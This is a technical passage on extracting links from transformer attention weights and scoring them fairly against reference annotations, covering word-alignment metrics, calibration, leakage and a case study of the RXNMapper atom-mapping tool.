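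*One-to-one matching* can be greedy or optimal. The greedy version takes the largest weight in the table, removes its row and column, and repeats. The optimal version finds the set of links with the largest total weight. Suppose a has weights of 0.50 on x and 0.45 on y, while b has 0.40 on x and 0.05 on y, with the rest of each row's weight on other columns. Greedy matching links a–x and then b–y, for a total of 0.55. Optimal matching links a–y and b–x, for a total of 0.85. Greedy matching is better when the largest weights are the most reliable, because it never gives up the largest remaining weight to increase the total.

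Jalili Sabet and colleagues measured the trade-off between these rules. Precision is the share of extracted links that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated links that the readout finds.

| Rule | English–German precision | Recall | English–Hindi precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual most-similar | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| The same, repeated | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
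| Optimal one-to-one matching | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The repeated version slightly lowers the scores of pairs in which one word already has a link, then applies the mutual rule a second time. It had the best balance on German. Optimal matching must link every word of the shorter sentence, which raises recall on Hindi but forces links on words that have no translation.

*Optimal transport* treats the tokens on each side as holding equal portions of some material and looks for the way to move it from one side to the other over the least total distance, where similar tokens are close together. When both sides have the same number of tokens, as in the example, the best plan is the optimal one-to-one matching; otherwise, some portions split. Dou and Neubig tried three ways of measuring distance, and the best gave error rates of 20.7 on German–English and 15.1 on French–English, compared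 with 17.4 and 5.6 for thresholds. Transport was also about ten times slower. The errors probably arise because every word has to send its whole portion somewhere, so function words without a counterpart still get links.

A dependency analysis should be a *spanning tree*, in which no chain of links returns to its start. Taking the largest weight in each row can produce such a chain, for example by linking "ate" to "apple" and "apple" to "ate". The Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm avoids this by finding the tree with the largest total weight.

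### What the constraints contribute

In the example, greedy matching on the forward weights links b to y because x and z are already taken, although b's largest weight is on x. If the true relation lets a and b share x, the link is wrong, and nothing in the output would show it. The backward weights also support b–y, but someone who ran only the forward version could not know that the link came from the one-to-one assumption.

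Assumptions can produce a good score even when the attention weights are random. If each side of a reaction has one sulphur, one nitrogen and two oxygens, random weights with a one-to-one rule map one atom in four correctly on average. Also requiring atoms to map to the same element raises this to three in four, because sulphur and nitrogen each have only one possible partner and each oxygen is right half the time.

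Accuracy is therefore worth reporting first for the largest weight alone and then with each constraint added, with a table of random weights run through the same steps. Schwaller and colleagues found that the same-element rule brought negligible improvements and concluded that the model had already learned it. Their method also forbids reusing atoms by default and raises the weights between neighbours of atoms it has already mapped. Both additions need the same comparison.

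Jalili Sabet and colleagues did this for word order by multiplying each score by 1 − 0.5(i/m − j/n)², where i and j are the positions of the two words and m and n are the lengths of their sentences. This favors words at similar relative positions. With simple word vectors that ignore context, it raised the F1 on English–Czech from 0.70 to 0.77. With multilingual BERT, which was more accurate to begin with, it lowered the F1 from 0.87 to 0.85 on English–Czech and from 0.54 to 0.41 on English–Hindi, where word order differs more.

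### Confidence scores

Several confidence scores for a link can be computed from the weights. The simplest is the link's share of the total summed weight in its row, which in the example is 0.68 for a–x, 0.50 for b–y and 0.71 for c–z. Another is its margin over the runner-up, which is only 0.10 for b–y. A third is the entropy of the row, which is high when the weight is spread over many tokens. Jalili Sabet and colleagues used entropy to remove the most doubtful links, about 5% of the total. On English–German, precision rose from 0.92 to 0.93 and recall fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

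Estimating confidence in a whole structure, such as a complete atom map, requires combining the scores of its links. Multiplying the scores treats the links as independent and lowers the result for long inputs, since 50 links scored 0.95 each give only 0.08. The lowest link score is often more useful for finding maps that someone should check.

Greedy matching can distort these scores. Once x and z are taken, y is the only option left for b, so rescaling b's row would give b–y a confidence of 1.0. The scores should come from the table before the rule removes anything.

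A score is calibrated if links with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. There is no reason to expect attention weights to meet this standard, because training never rewards a weight for matching the probability that a link is correct. If the rest of the row is spread thinly, a head might give the correct token its largest weight nearly every time, even though that weight is only 0.3. Concentrated scores aren't necessarily calibrated either. Thorstenson found that, of several methods, averaging ten heads gave both the most concentrated and the most accurate contact scores. This helps in choosing between methods, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular pair is in contact.

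Checking calibration requires annotated links that were not used to choose the head or tune the rules. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of links with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For example, if 600 links have an average confidence of 0.90 and are correct 95% of the time, while 400 have an average confidence of 0.60 and are correct 70% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Accuracy is higher than confidence in both groups, so the confidence scores are too low.

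Small groups make this check unreliable. With 50 links and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of almost 6 points, and more if many of the links come from the same few sentences. If the scores rank links well but have the wrong scale, isotonic regression on the selection data can fit a non-decreasing curve from score to accuracy. The test set then shows whether the curve holds on new examples. The curve may not carry over to another language pair or reaction type, where the same weight can correspond to a different error rate.

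## Scoring the links against annotations

The frozen readout returns a set of links A, and the reference annotation contains a set R. The best way to summarise their overlap depends mainly on how rare true links are and on whether people will use single links or complete structures.

### Precision, recall and alignment error rate

In terms of these two sets, the formulas for precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, are:

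precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall each mean little without the other, because a readout that returns only its safest link can have a precision of 1, and one that links every pair has a recall of 1. Accuracy over all pairs is even less informative. Two 20-word sentences have 400 word pairs, and if 20 of those pairs are links, a readout that returns nothing is 95% accurate.

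Annotators of word alignments often mark two kinds of link. A sure link has to be there, while a possible link, such as one inside a loosely translated idiom, may be there or not. Every sure link also counts as possible. With S for the sure links and P for all possible ones, precision becomes |A ∩ P| / |A| and recall becomes |A ∩ S| / |S|. The alignment error rate (AER) combines them:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

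The computational linguist Alexander Fraser gives a small example with four sure links and two that are only possible. Two readouts each return four links.

| | Readout 1 | Readout 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure links found | 2 | 1 |
| Merely possible links found | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong links | 2 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| AER | 1 − (2 + 2)/8 = 0.50 | 1 − (1 + 3)/8 = 0.50 |

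The second readout misses three of the four sure links and has a lower F1, but its AER is the same. This is because 1 − AER is an arithmetic mean of precision and recall, weighted by |A| and |S|, so high precision can make up for low recall. A readout can therefore get a good AER by returning only a few safe links. One French–English benchmark has 4,376 sure and 19,222 possible links in 484 sentences. Returning exactly the sure links would give a perfect AER of 0 but leave out more than 14,000 possible links.

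Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, tested on this benchmark whether a better AER goes with better translation. They trained translation systems on alignments of varying quality and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. AER explained only 16% of the variance in BLEU. After they re-annotated 110 of the sentences with sure links only, F1 explained 67%, and a version of F1 that gives recall slightly more weight explained 85%. They recommended against using AER.

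AER is still in use. *Lexical Tone and Word Order Matter in Translation* (2026) reports an AER of 39.42% for its Chinese alignments, along with a precision of 80.47% and a recall of 48.52%. Precision and recall are more useful because they show that most of the predicted links are right and that about half of the reference links are missing. If every reference link is sure, AER equals 1 − F1 and the problem disappears.

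### Whole-map accuracy

Whole-map accuracy is the share of inputs for which every link is correct. It suits atom maps because swapping two atoms can make a map describe the reaction differently. It is much lower than per-link accuracy. If each link is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, a map with 26 links is fully correct with probability 0.99²⁶, or about 77%, and a map with 50 links about 61%.

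Errors are rarely independent, though. One hundred maps of 26 atoms contain 2,600 links. If 1% are wrong, that is 26 links. If each wrong link falls in a different map, 74 maps are correct. If errors always come from two atoms swapping places, each faulty map has at least two wrong links, so at least 87 maps are correct. If all 26 wrong links fall in the same map, 99 maps are correct. The accuracy per link is 99% in all three cases, so it is worth reporting both that accuracy and the share of maps that are entirely correct, along with the sizes of the maps.

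### Ranked pairs when true links are rare

A readout of protein contacts usually scores every pair of positions instead of listing links. The usual measure is the share of the L/2 highest-scoring pairs that are real contacts, where L is the length of the protein. Thorstenson counts only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain, which are the hardest to predict, and defines a contact as two positions within 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A protein of 200 positions has 15,576 such pairs, and the measure uses the top 100.

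Top-L/2 precision reflects how people use the scores, since they look only at the best candidates. But if L/2 is 100 and the protein has just 60 long-range contacts, even a perfect ranking scores 0.60. The measure is also coarse because it ignores everything below the cut. *Comparing discriminating abilities of evaluation metrics in link prediction* (2024) tested this on artificial networks in which one parameter sets how predictable the links are. Precision was clearly worse than measures that use the whole ranking, such as the area under the ROC curve, at detecting small differences in predictability.

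That area, the AUROC, measures how often a true pair outscores a false one, and it can be high even when the readout is useless. Suppose the protein above has 100 long-range contacts, and a readout ranks 155 false pairs above all of them and the rest below. Those 155 are 1% of the false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.99. The top 100 pairs contain no contacts, so the top-L/2 precision is 0.

Other measures also hide the problem when they are computed on only a sample of the false pairs. *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (2024) describes a network with 100,000 true links, 99.9 million false pairs, and a bad model that ranks a million false pairs above every true one. Average precision, the mean of the precision at each true link's rank, is about 0.05 over all pairs. If the test set contains only as many false pairs as true ones, it is 0.95.

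The same gap appears in real data. Menand and Seshadhri (2024), in *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings*, took each node's ten best-scoring partners and divided the number of true ones by ten, or by the node's number of true partners if that was smaller. On one social network, the method with the highest AUROC, 0.96, averaged only 0.27 on this measure. Applying the same calculation to the rows of an attention table shows whether a typical token gets useful links.

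People often recommend the area under the precision–recall curve instead. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that random guessing gives an area equal to the share of true pairs, whereas a random AUROC is always 0.5. In the protein example that share is 0.006, so an area of 0.2 would be far better than chance. The baseline differs between proteins, so their areas are hard to compare.

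McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that this area is generally better when true cases are rare. They show that

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

where AUPRC is the precision–recall area, t is the score of a randomly drawn true pair, FPR(t) is the share of false pairs that score above t, and π is the share of true pairs. The only difference that depends on the model is the division by P(score > t), which gives mistakes near the top of the ranking more weight. Rarity alone therefore doesn't settle the choice. A readout that keeps only the top pairs needs a measure that punishes mistakes there, while AUROC is reasonable for comparing heads with no particular use in mind. McDermott and colleagues also prove that the precision–recall area can favour improvements in groups with more true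 cases. If someone pools the pairs of many proteins, the score may mostly reflect proteins rich in contacts, so it is safer to score each protein and average.

### Errors in the reference

Reference annotations contain errors too. If the reference is right on 95% of links, the readout is right on 97%, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on about 92%, so the readout scores below its true accuracy. If both make the same mistakes, those mistakes count as correct and the score is too high.

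When software generates reference annotations from rules, one bad rule repeats its error wherever it applies. In *RXNMapper-v2*, Grandjean, Raffaud and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used set of patent reactions with software-generated atom maps. They found typing errors in the reactions, wrong maps, and reactions with several plausible maps. They checked only the reactions on which two models differed and found about 100 unreliable references that an earlier automatic clean-up had missed.

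The number of sure links in a human-made reference depends heavily on the annotation instructions. Fraser and Marcu's original benchmark has about 9 sure links per sentence, but their re-annotation of the first 110 sentences has about 21. The number also depends on how the annotators' work is merged. *Annotated Guidelines and Building Reference Corpus for Myanmar-English Word Alignment* (2019) merged the work of four annotators by majority and marked ties as possible links. Only 29% of the 7,486 links were marked sure, so recall is calculated from about 2,170 links. Each annotator's AER against the merged reference was near zero, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the reference contains the annotators' own links. Agreement between annotators before merging is more informative.

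Physical measurements, such as protein structures, don't depend on an annotator's opinion about each pair, but someone still has to choose what counts as a contact. With a cut-off of 8 ångströms, a pair 7.9 ångströms apart is a contact and a pair 8.1 apart is not, although the difference may be within measurement error. The definition also varies. Thorstenson measures from a different atom in each of two benchmarks, and the group that published one of those benchmarks used a cut-off of 10 ångströms and the top L pairs, so the group's precision figures are not comparable with Thorstenson's for the same proteins.

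### Auditing without favouring the model

People usually look for reference errors where the model and the reference disagree. This is efficient, but it can only raise the model's score, because nobody checks the links that both get wrong. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, an early work on aligning sentences, inspected over 500 places where two aligners differed and estimated an error rate of 0.4% for one by assuming an error rate of 0.6% for the other. It needed that assumption because disagreements show which aligner is better and by how much, but not how often both are wrong.

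A fairer audit has five steps.

1. Take all disagreements, or a random sample of them, and a random sample of agreements.
2. Show the reviewer two candidate links in random order without saying where they came from. For an agreement, add the readout's second choice as a decoy, so that the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of case apart.
3. Let the reviewer accept either link, both or neither.
4. Give some cases to a second reviewer and report how often the two agree.
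5. Correct the reference once, before scoring any new version of the readout.

Suppose a readout agrees with the reference on 900 of 1,000 links, and reviewers judge it right on 40 of the other 100. Reviewing only the disagreements would raise its estimated accuracy from 90% to 94%. But if reviewers also check 200 of the agreements and find 6 wrong, about 27 of the 900 are probably wrong, and the corrected estimate is 91.3%.

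### When several answers are correct

The scorer should treat structures that differ only by symmetry as the same. For example, the two oxygens of a symmetric group are interchangeable, so swapping them isn't an error. This can matter a lot for atom maps. Grandjean and colleagues found that one model's accuracy differed by almost 5 points depending on whether the scoring accounted for symmetry.

In other cases, two different answers are both defensible. The best remedy is to list every defensible answer in the reference and count a match with any of them as correct. *asr_eval* (2026), a toolkit for scoring speech recognition, does this for transcripts. It compared the output of several models with its annotation and found that some apparent errors were valid options the annotator had overlooked. The lists are therefore rarely complete at first, and the rules for a fair audit apply to additions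 as well.

A readout can also return several answers. *MAPPA* (Zou, Nieto Faza and colleagues, 2026) separates reference coverage, the share of reactions for which the reference map is among those returned, from top-1 accuracy, the share for which the single chosen map is the reference. It cites a study that listed every map with the fewest bond changes for 241 reactions. The correct map was always on the list, so coverage was 100%, but it was the only map listed for just 151 reactions. The other 90 had at least two candidates each, so a random choice from each list would be right for at most 81% of the 241 reactions on average. A coverage figure needs to come with the number of answers returned, since returning more answers can raise coverage but not lower it.

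The third option is to drop ambiguous cases. Grandjean and colleagues' filter for ambiguous or badly formatted references reduced one test set from 16,248 reactions to 13,862. The resulting score is cleaner, but it covers only about six in seven reactions, and the excluded ones may be harder than the rest.

### Leakage and clean splits

Leakage is overlap between the data used for training or head selection and the data used for scoring. A separate test set prevents leakage from head selection, but leakage from pretraining is harder to avoid. Self-supervised models train on huge collections of text, reactions or proteins, which often include public benchmarks. Grandjean and colleagues trained one model on all 15 million reactions of a commercial database, without their maps, and drew a test set from the same database. The aligner in *Lexical Tone and Word Order Matter in Translation* also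 trained on the benchmark sentences, without the links.

Scoring the links on inputs from the model's training data is legitimate if the aim is to annotate that same collection. But the model may have fitted those inputs or close relatives of them, in which case the score overstates how well the readout will work on new inputs. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because related proteins share contacts and news articles repeat each other's sentences.

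A clean split should use only items that were published after the pretraining data ends and have no close match in that data. These items should be divided between the selection and test sets by group, with each document, patent or protein family kept entirely in one set, because links from the same document are not independent.

Thorstenson's split shows how much test data this removes. It started with 553 proteins published after September 2022, later than the training data of the model ESM-2. Only 56 had no match with at least 50% identical sequence over at least 80% of their length. Of these, 39 were long enough for long-range scoring, and 10 of those were set aside for choosing heads, which left 29 for the test. A strict filter removes most new proteins because most resemble known ones, and the same is likely true of text. The split is also clean only for models trained before the cut-off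 date.

Scores on such a split can be far lower. Thorstenson's readouts scored 30 to 36 points lower than on an older benchmark, although some of that drop may be because the new proteins are harder. Comparing two readouts of the same model on the same proteins is safer than comparing absolute scores.

### Putting an interval on the score

For independent links, the Wilson interval works well even for small samples and scores close to 100%. With n links, a measured accuracy p, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

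(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026), one author checked 100 sampled alignments of technical terms and found four errors. The confidence interval for the error rate is 1.6% to 9.8%. For one type of term variation, the author found no errors in ten cases, but the interval still extends to 28%.

Links from the same sentence or protein tend to be right or wrong together, so this interval is too narrow. With m links per sentence and a correlation ρ between their errors, n links are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 1,000 links from 50 sentences of 20 links each, with ρ = 0.1, are equivalent to about 345 independent links. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 1.3.

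The bootstrap accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. It draws sentences, reactions or proteins at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, recomputes the score, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores. It tends to be slightly too narrow when there are only a few dozen groups, and it doesn't reflect errors in the reference or leakage.

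Small clean splits give wide intervals. If precision varies between proteins with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 553 proteins is uncertain by about 1.7 points in either direction, and the average over 29 by about 7. The difference between two readouts can be estimated much more precisely, because both are scored on the same easy and hard proteins. Thorstenson therefore computed the difference for each protein and resampled those differences 10,000 times. With 29 proteins, a 9-point advantage was clearly distinguishable from zero. The advantage also appeared in three other models, but Thorstenson notes that the results are correlated because all four models were scored on the same 29 proteins.

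## Atom maps from a model of chemical reactions

An atom map links each atom in the product of a chemical reaction to the atom in the starting materials that it came from. Chemists use these maps to see which bonds a reaction breaks and forms, and programs that plan syntheses derive their reaction rules from them. Drawing a map by hand generally takes more than a minute, and patent collections contain millions of reactions. RXNMapper, which Schwaller and colleagues published in 2021, reads the maps off one attention head of a model trained only on unmapped reactions. Other groups have since reported accuracies from 49% to 98% for it, using different reactions, references and scoring rules.

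### A reaction as a line of text

RXNMapper works on SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign for a double bond, parentheses for a side branch, and digits for the points where a ring closes. The notation omits most hydrogens. In a reaction, dots separate the molecules, and two angle brackets separate the starting materials from the product. The reaction of acetic acid with ethanol, which gives ethyl acetate, becomes

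CC(=O)O.OCC>>CC(=O)OCC

The product has four carbons and two oxygens, and the starting materials have four carbons and three oxygens. The third oxygen leaves as water, which the record omits. There are 4! × 3 × 2 = 144 one-to-one maps between atoms of the same element. Most of them would break bonds unnecessarily, but two are hard to tell apart. They differ in whether the oxygen that joins the two halves of the ester comes from the ethanol or from the OH group of the acid. Either way, the reaction breaks one carbon–oxygen bond and forms another, so counting bonds doesn't show which map is right.

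An ester's bridging oxygen comes from the alcohol in an ordinary esterification, but from the acid in the Mitsunobu reaction, which makes the same kind of ester with the help of two extra reagents. A mapper therefore has to take the reagents into account, and a record that leaves them out doesn't show where the oxygen came from.

### From masked atoms to a map

Schwaller and colleagues used a public collection of reactions from US patents. They deleted its atom maps and removed duplicates, which left 2.8 million reactions, including some that appeared twice in slightly different notation. They gave each atom its own token and trained a model to fill in masked parts of the text.

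The model is a small version of ALBERT, a variant of BERT in which all layers share one set of learned weights. It has 12 layers of 8 heads but only about 770,000 parameters, compared with 12 million in the standard ALBERT, and training took 48 hours on a single graphics processor. Because the layers share weights, head 6 uses the same query and key matrices in every layer, and only the token vectors it receives change. The 96 tables of attention weights come from eight sets of matrices.

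The group first noticed heads that link product atoms to reactant atoms in plots of the attention weights. To choose one, they scored the candidates on 996 reactions drawn from a set of 50,000 patent reactions. The reference maps for this set come from NameRXN, a program that recognises reaction types using hand-written rules. The best configuration used head 6 in layer 11. Luck can have raised the score only slightly, since the group chose among just 96 heads and scored them on 996 reactions, and the test used other reactions. But choosing the head required the 996 maps as labels, so the group's description of the approach as "completely unsupervised" is true of the training but not of the whole tool.

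The mapping itself has six steps.

1. Add up the attention weights between product atoms and reactant atoms in both directions.
2. Set the weights between atoms of different elements to zero.
3. Link the pair with the largest weight.
4. Set all other weights of these two atoms to zero, so that neither gets a second link.
5. Multiply by 90 the weights between the neighbours of the product atom and the neighbours of the reactant atom.
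6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every product atom has a link.

Reactions in the test set average 43.3 atoms in the starting materials and 26.1 in the product, because patents list solvents and reagents but only the main product. Mapping from the product correctly leaves the surplus atoms without links.

Two weights add up to at most 2, so the factor of 90 in step 5 raises even a weight of 0.03 between neighbours above any unmultiplied weight. After the first link, the procedure therefore extends the map along the bonds and returns to the unmodified weights only when it runs out of neighbours. This assumes that atoms bonded to each other before the reaction usually still are afterwards.

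With the multiplier, the first link can determine which reactant the ester's joining oxygen is mapped to, rather than the oxygen's own weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this oxygen has a summed weight of 0.5 on the acid's OH and 0.4 on the ethanol's oxygen. If the first link falls on the carbon next to it in the ethanol half, the weight on the ethanol's oxygen rises to 36 and the oxygen is mapped there. If the first link falls on the acid's C=O carbon instead, the weight on the acid's OH rises to 45 and the oxygen is mapped to the acid. The main article doesn't report the accuracy without the multiplier, so the published figure reflects the head and the multiplier together.

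### How 96.8% became 99.4%

Schwaller and colleagues tested RXNMapper on the other 49,000 reactions of the patent set, counting a reaction as correct only if the whole map matched the reference. They then checked all 1,551 mismatches by hand and judged 284 of the maps wrong, 415 equivalent to the reference and 436 better than it. Another 369 reactions were questionable, probably because of errors in extracting them from the patents, and 47 lacked the reagents needed to determine the mechanism. The table shows how each group changes the score.

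| What counts | Correct | Out of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only maps that match the reference | 47,449 | 49,000 | 96.8% |
| Also the 415 equivalent maps | 47,864 | 49,000 | 97.7% |
| Also the 436 maps judged better | 48,300 | 49,000 | 98.6% |
| The same, without the 416 questionable or incomplete reactions | 48,300 | 48,584 | 99.4% |

Equivalent maps should clearly count as correct. Counting the 436 "better" maps as well adds almost a percentage point, but relies on the judgement of the people who built the tool. More seriously, the hand check covered only mismatches, so any mistake that RXNMapper shares with NameRXN is still counted among the 47,449 matches.

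Later work suggests that there are many such reactions. Chen, An and colleagues (2024), in *Precise atom-to-atom mapping for organic reactions via human-in-the-loop machine learning*, trained a mapper called LocalMapper on maps drawn by chemists. In each of five rounds, the chemists mapped 200 reactions from the same set of 50,000, and the group retrained the model. The model then predicted all the other maps, each of which implies a template, or pattern of bond changes. A prediction counted as confident if the chemists had already verified its template, and the next 200 reactions came from those without confident predictions. LocalMapper's final layer computes a softmax over reactant atoms, like an attention head, but it is trained directly to put weight on the atom that the chemists chose.

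RXNMapper scored 98.1% against the NameRXN maps of 48,830 reactions, while LocalMapper scored only 91.5%. RXNMapper's figure is above 96.8% because this comparison excludes problematic reactions and accepts equivalent maps. Chen and colleagues then checked 3,000 of LocalMapper's confident predictions by hand and found all of them correct. Since 97% of its predictions were confident, they estimated its true accuracy at 98.5%.

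These figures imply a minimum number of errors that RXNMapper shares with the reference. LocalMapper differs from the reference on 8.5% of reactions but is wrong on about 1.5%, so the reference must be wrong on at least 7.0%. RXNMapper differs from the reference on 1.9%, so it repeats the reference's mistake on at least 5.1% of reactions, or about 2,500. That would put its accuracy at no more than 95%, well below 99.4%. The calculation assumes that each reaction has only one correct map, apart from equivalent ones, and it relies on chemists from the group that built LocalMapper. Choosing RXNMapper's head on NameRXN's maps may have contributed to the shared errors, because this method rewards agreement with NameRXN's mistakes as much as with its correct maps.

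### RXNMapper-v2

In October 2026, Grandjean and colleagues, including two of RXNMapper's original developers, published a new version with a new reference. The errors they found in the old reference include a Mitsunobu reaction whose record lists the reagents as "Ph3" instead of triphenylphosphine and DEAD. Without those names, nothing in the text distinguishes the reaction from an ordinary esterification. In another reaction, the oxygen of an amide could plausibly have come from any of three oxygens in the starting materials.

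The new reference comes from Pistachio, a commercial database. The group sampled up to ten reactions from each of its 2,460 reaction classes and used 4,533 for selection and 16,248 for testing. After they removed references with ambiguous formats, 13,862 test reactions remained. Rare reaction types count as much as common ones in this sample, so it is much harder than a random set of reactions from patents.

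They also changed how they compare maps. Comparing maps as text counts a different numbering of interchangeable atoms as an error. The new evaluation turns each mapped reaction into a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and checks whether the predicted and reference graphs have the same structure. This changed the original RXNMapper's measured accuracy by 4.92 points, more than any improvement to the model did on the same test set. The table gives accuracy in percent, measured by graph comparison.

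| Test set | RXNMapper | RXNMapper-v2 | RXNMapper-P | LocalMapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden (1,758 reactions) | 86.42 | 89.12 | 88.23 | 89.02 |
| Pistachio (13,862) | 85.10 | 87.25 | 87.96 | 80.59 |
| AstraZeneca (103,286) | 96.79 | 97.34 | 97.35 | 94.13 |

Golden is a public benchmark with curated maps, and the AstraZeneca set contains the company's own recent medicinal chemistry. RXNMapper-v2 has the same architecture and training reactions as the original. RXNMapper-P trained on all 15 million reactions in Pistachio. For both models, the group compared the eight heads in each of the last three layers at 150 points during training, 3,600 candidates in total.

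Grandjean and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than additional training data. On Pistachio, v2 gains 2.15 points over the original and RXNMapper-P adds only 0.71, or 98 reactions. On Golden, RXNMapper-P does worse than v2 and slightly worse than LocalMapper. There is good evidence that more data helped little, at least for a fixed number of training steps. The evidence for selection is weaker because the group both reselected the head and retrained the model with new code, since the original training scripts were never released. Reselecting a head in the original model would have separated the two effects.

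Whether RXNMapper beats LocalMapper depends on who made the reference maps. LocalMapper is ahead of the original RXNMapper on Golden, where people curated the maps, but behind on Pistachio and the AstraZeneca reactions, where the maps come from NextMove, the company that makes NameRXN. On the old patent set, LocalMapper was also behind when scored against NameRXN's maps, until chemists checked the predictions. Grandjean and colleagues suggest that LocalMapper does worse because it learned from a narrower range of reactions, which is plausible for Pistachio. But the new scores can't rule out that RXNMapper again benefits from sharing errors with the reference, and all three RXNMapper heads were chosen using maps from NextMove's software.

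All four mappers got the same 824 Pistachio reactions wrong, 5.9% of the test set. Always picking the best of the four maps would therefore give only 94.1% accuracy. The paper attributes these cases to rearrangements and other complicated transformations, or to remaining ambiguity in the reference, but doesn't say how many belong to each. Checking a few hundred by hand would show how much of the 5.9% comes from mapper errors.

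### Reactions from living cells

Phan, Nguyen Song and Stadler (2026), in *SynRXN*, scored four mappers on five sets of reactions, two of them biochemical. GraphormerMapper is trained similarly to RXNMapper but applies a transformer to molecular graphs instead of text. It averages attention weights to get a map, according to Astero and Rousu (2024) in *Learning symmetry-aware atom mapping in chemical reactions through deep graph matching*. RDTool is an older program that looks for the map with the fewest changed bonds. The last row comes from *Neural Petri Flows for Chemical Reactions*, in which Escrig Molina and Probst (2026) scored their own rule-based mapper on the same sets. The numbers are percentages of correct maps.

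| Mapper | Patents (3,000) | Golden (1,785) | Complex organic (491) | *E. coli* (273) | Recon3D (382) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RXNMapper | 93.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 72.5 | 48.7 |
| GraphormerMapper | 95.1 | 89.6 | 92.9 | 42.1 | 34.8 |
| LocalMapper | 97.8 | 89.1 | 92.7 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| RDTool | 90.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 78.0 | 55.0 |
| Neural Petri flows | 92.1 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 57.9 |

The patent reactions come from the set that RXNMapper had apparently mapped very accurately, but the reference maps here are from the LocalMapper study. RXNMapper scores 93.5% on them, which is consistent with the 95% ceiling implied by the shared errors. LocalMapper's 97.8% may slightly overstate its accuracy, since it was trained on reactions from the same set.

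All the learned mappers do much worse on the biochemical sets, where RDTool, the weakest mapper on organic reactions, beats them all. This is probably because RXNMapper and LocalMapper were trained on patents, where enzyme reactions are uncommon, while RDTool's bond-counting rule works the same way on any reaction.

The drop to 48.7% on Recon3D, a model of human metabolism, is partly an artefact of the reference maps. Escrig Molina and Probst found that only 5 of the 382 are clean one-to-one maps. The others repeat atom numbers, which limits the score of any mapper that gives each atom a single partner. Of the 273 *E. coli* references, 257 are clean, so the 72.5% is more believable, although RDTool leads there by only 15 reactions. The best evidence of a real weakness comes from EnzymeMap, a collection of enzyme reactions. On 41,510 of them, RXNMapper scored 77.9% and the rule-based mapper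 of Escrig Molina and Probst scored 88.7%.

### Counting bonds instead of training a model

The mapper in *Neural Petri Flows* has no learned weights, which makes it a useful baseline for the attention readout. It searches for the map that breaks and forms the fewest bonds, including bonds between carbon and hydrogen. If several maps tie, it chooses the one with the fewest changes of bond order and charge. Three further rules break any remaining ties, and the last selects maps in which a new group attaches to a carbon such as the one in C=O while another group leaves it. In the ester example, this rule traces the joining oxygen to the ethanol, which is right for an ordinary esterification but would be wrong for a Mitsunobu reaction.

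On 1,760 Golden reactions, counting broken and formed bonds alone mapped 81.3% correctly, RXNMapper 85.6% and the full set of rules 88.8%. Masked training thus gave RXNMapper about 4 points more than plain bond counting, while adding a few rules from chemistry gave 7.5 points more. Escrig Molina and Probst chose the last three rules by looking at the correct maps of 200 Golden reactions, but the rules still led on the other 1,560, by 88.5% to 85.6%. The two methods also fail on different reactions, since only the rules were right on 112 of those 1,560 and only RXNMapper on 66. On the patent reactions, RXNMapper led by 1.4 points.

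MAPPA, the mapper that Zou and colleagues published as a preprint in November 2026, returns a set of candidate maps for each reaction. It grows fragments that fit both sides of the reaction, combines them into many maps, and keeps those with at most five more bond changes than the lowest number found. The reference map was among the candidates for 99.0% of Golden reactions. This measures coverage, so it isn't comparable with the 83.6% that RXNMapper reached with one answer per reaction in the same study. The search takes 3.2 seconds of processor time per Golden reaction, while Schwaller and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds for RXNMapper on patent reactions. Zou and colleagues consider learned mappers well suited to choosing among MAPPA's candidates. Always choosing the candidate with the fewest bond changes would miss the reference map for 12% of Golden reactions.

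Scores on the Golden benchmark can't be compared directly across papers. Four groups tested RXNMapper on versions of it and got 83.6%, 85.6%, 86.4% and 87.4%, a spread wider than the gap between RXNMapper and LocalMapper in any one group's results. The groups kept between 1,758 and 1,851 reactions and used different rules for equivalent maps. RDTool's scores differ much more, with 82.5% in *SynRXN* and 55.6% in the MAPPA study. The MAPPA study scored only 66 more reactions, too few to explain a 27-point gap, so the settings or the scoring must differ as well.

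The unit of scoring can matter even more. Astero and Rousu report 97.3% accuracy for their supervised mapper AMNet, but they count correctly mapped atoms rather than complete maps. If errors were independent across atoms, only 49% of maps for products with 26 atoms would be fully correct.

### Typical errors

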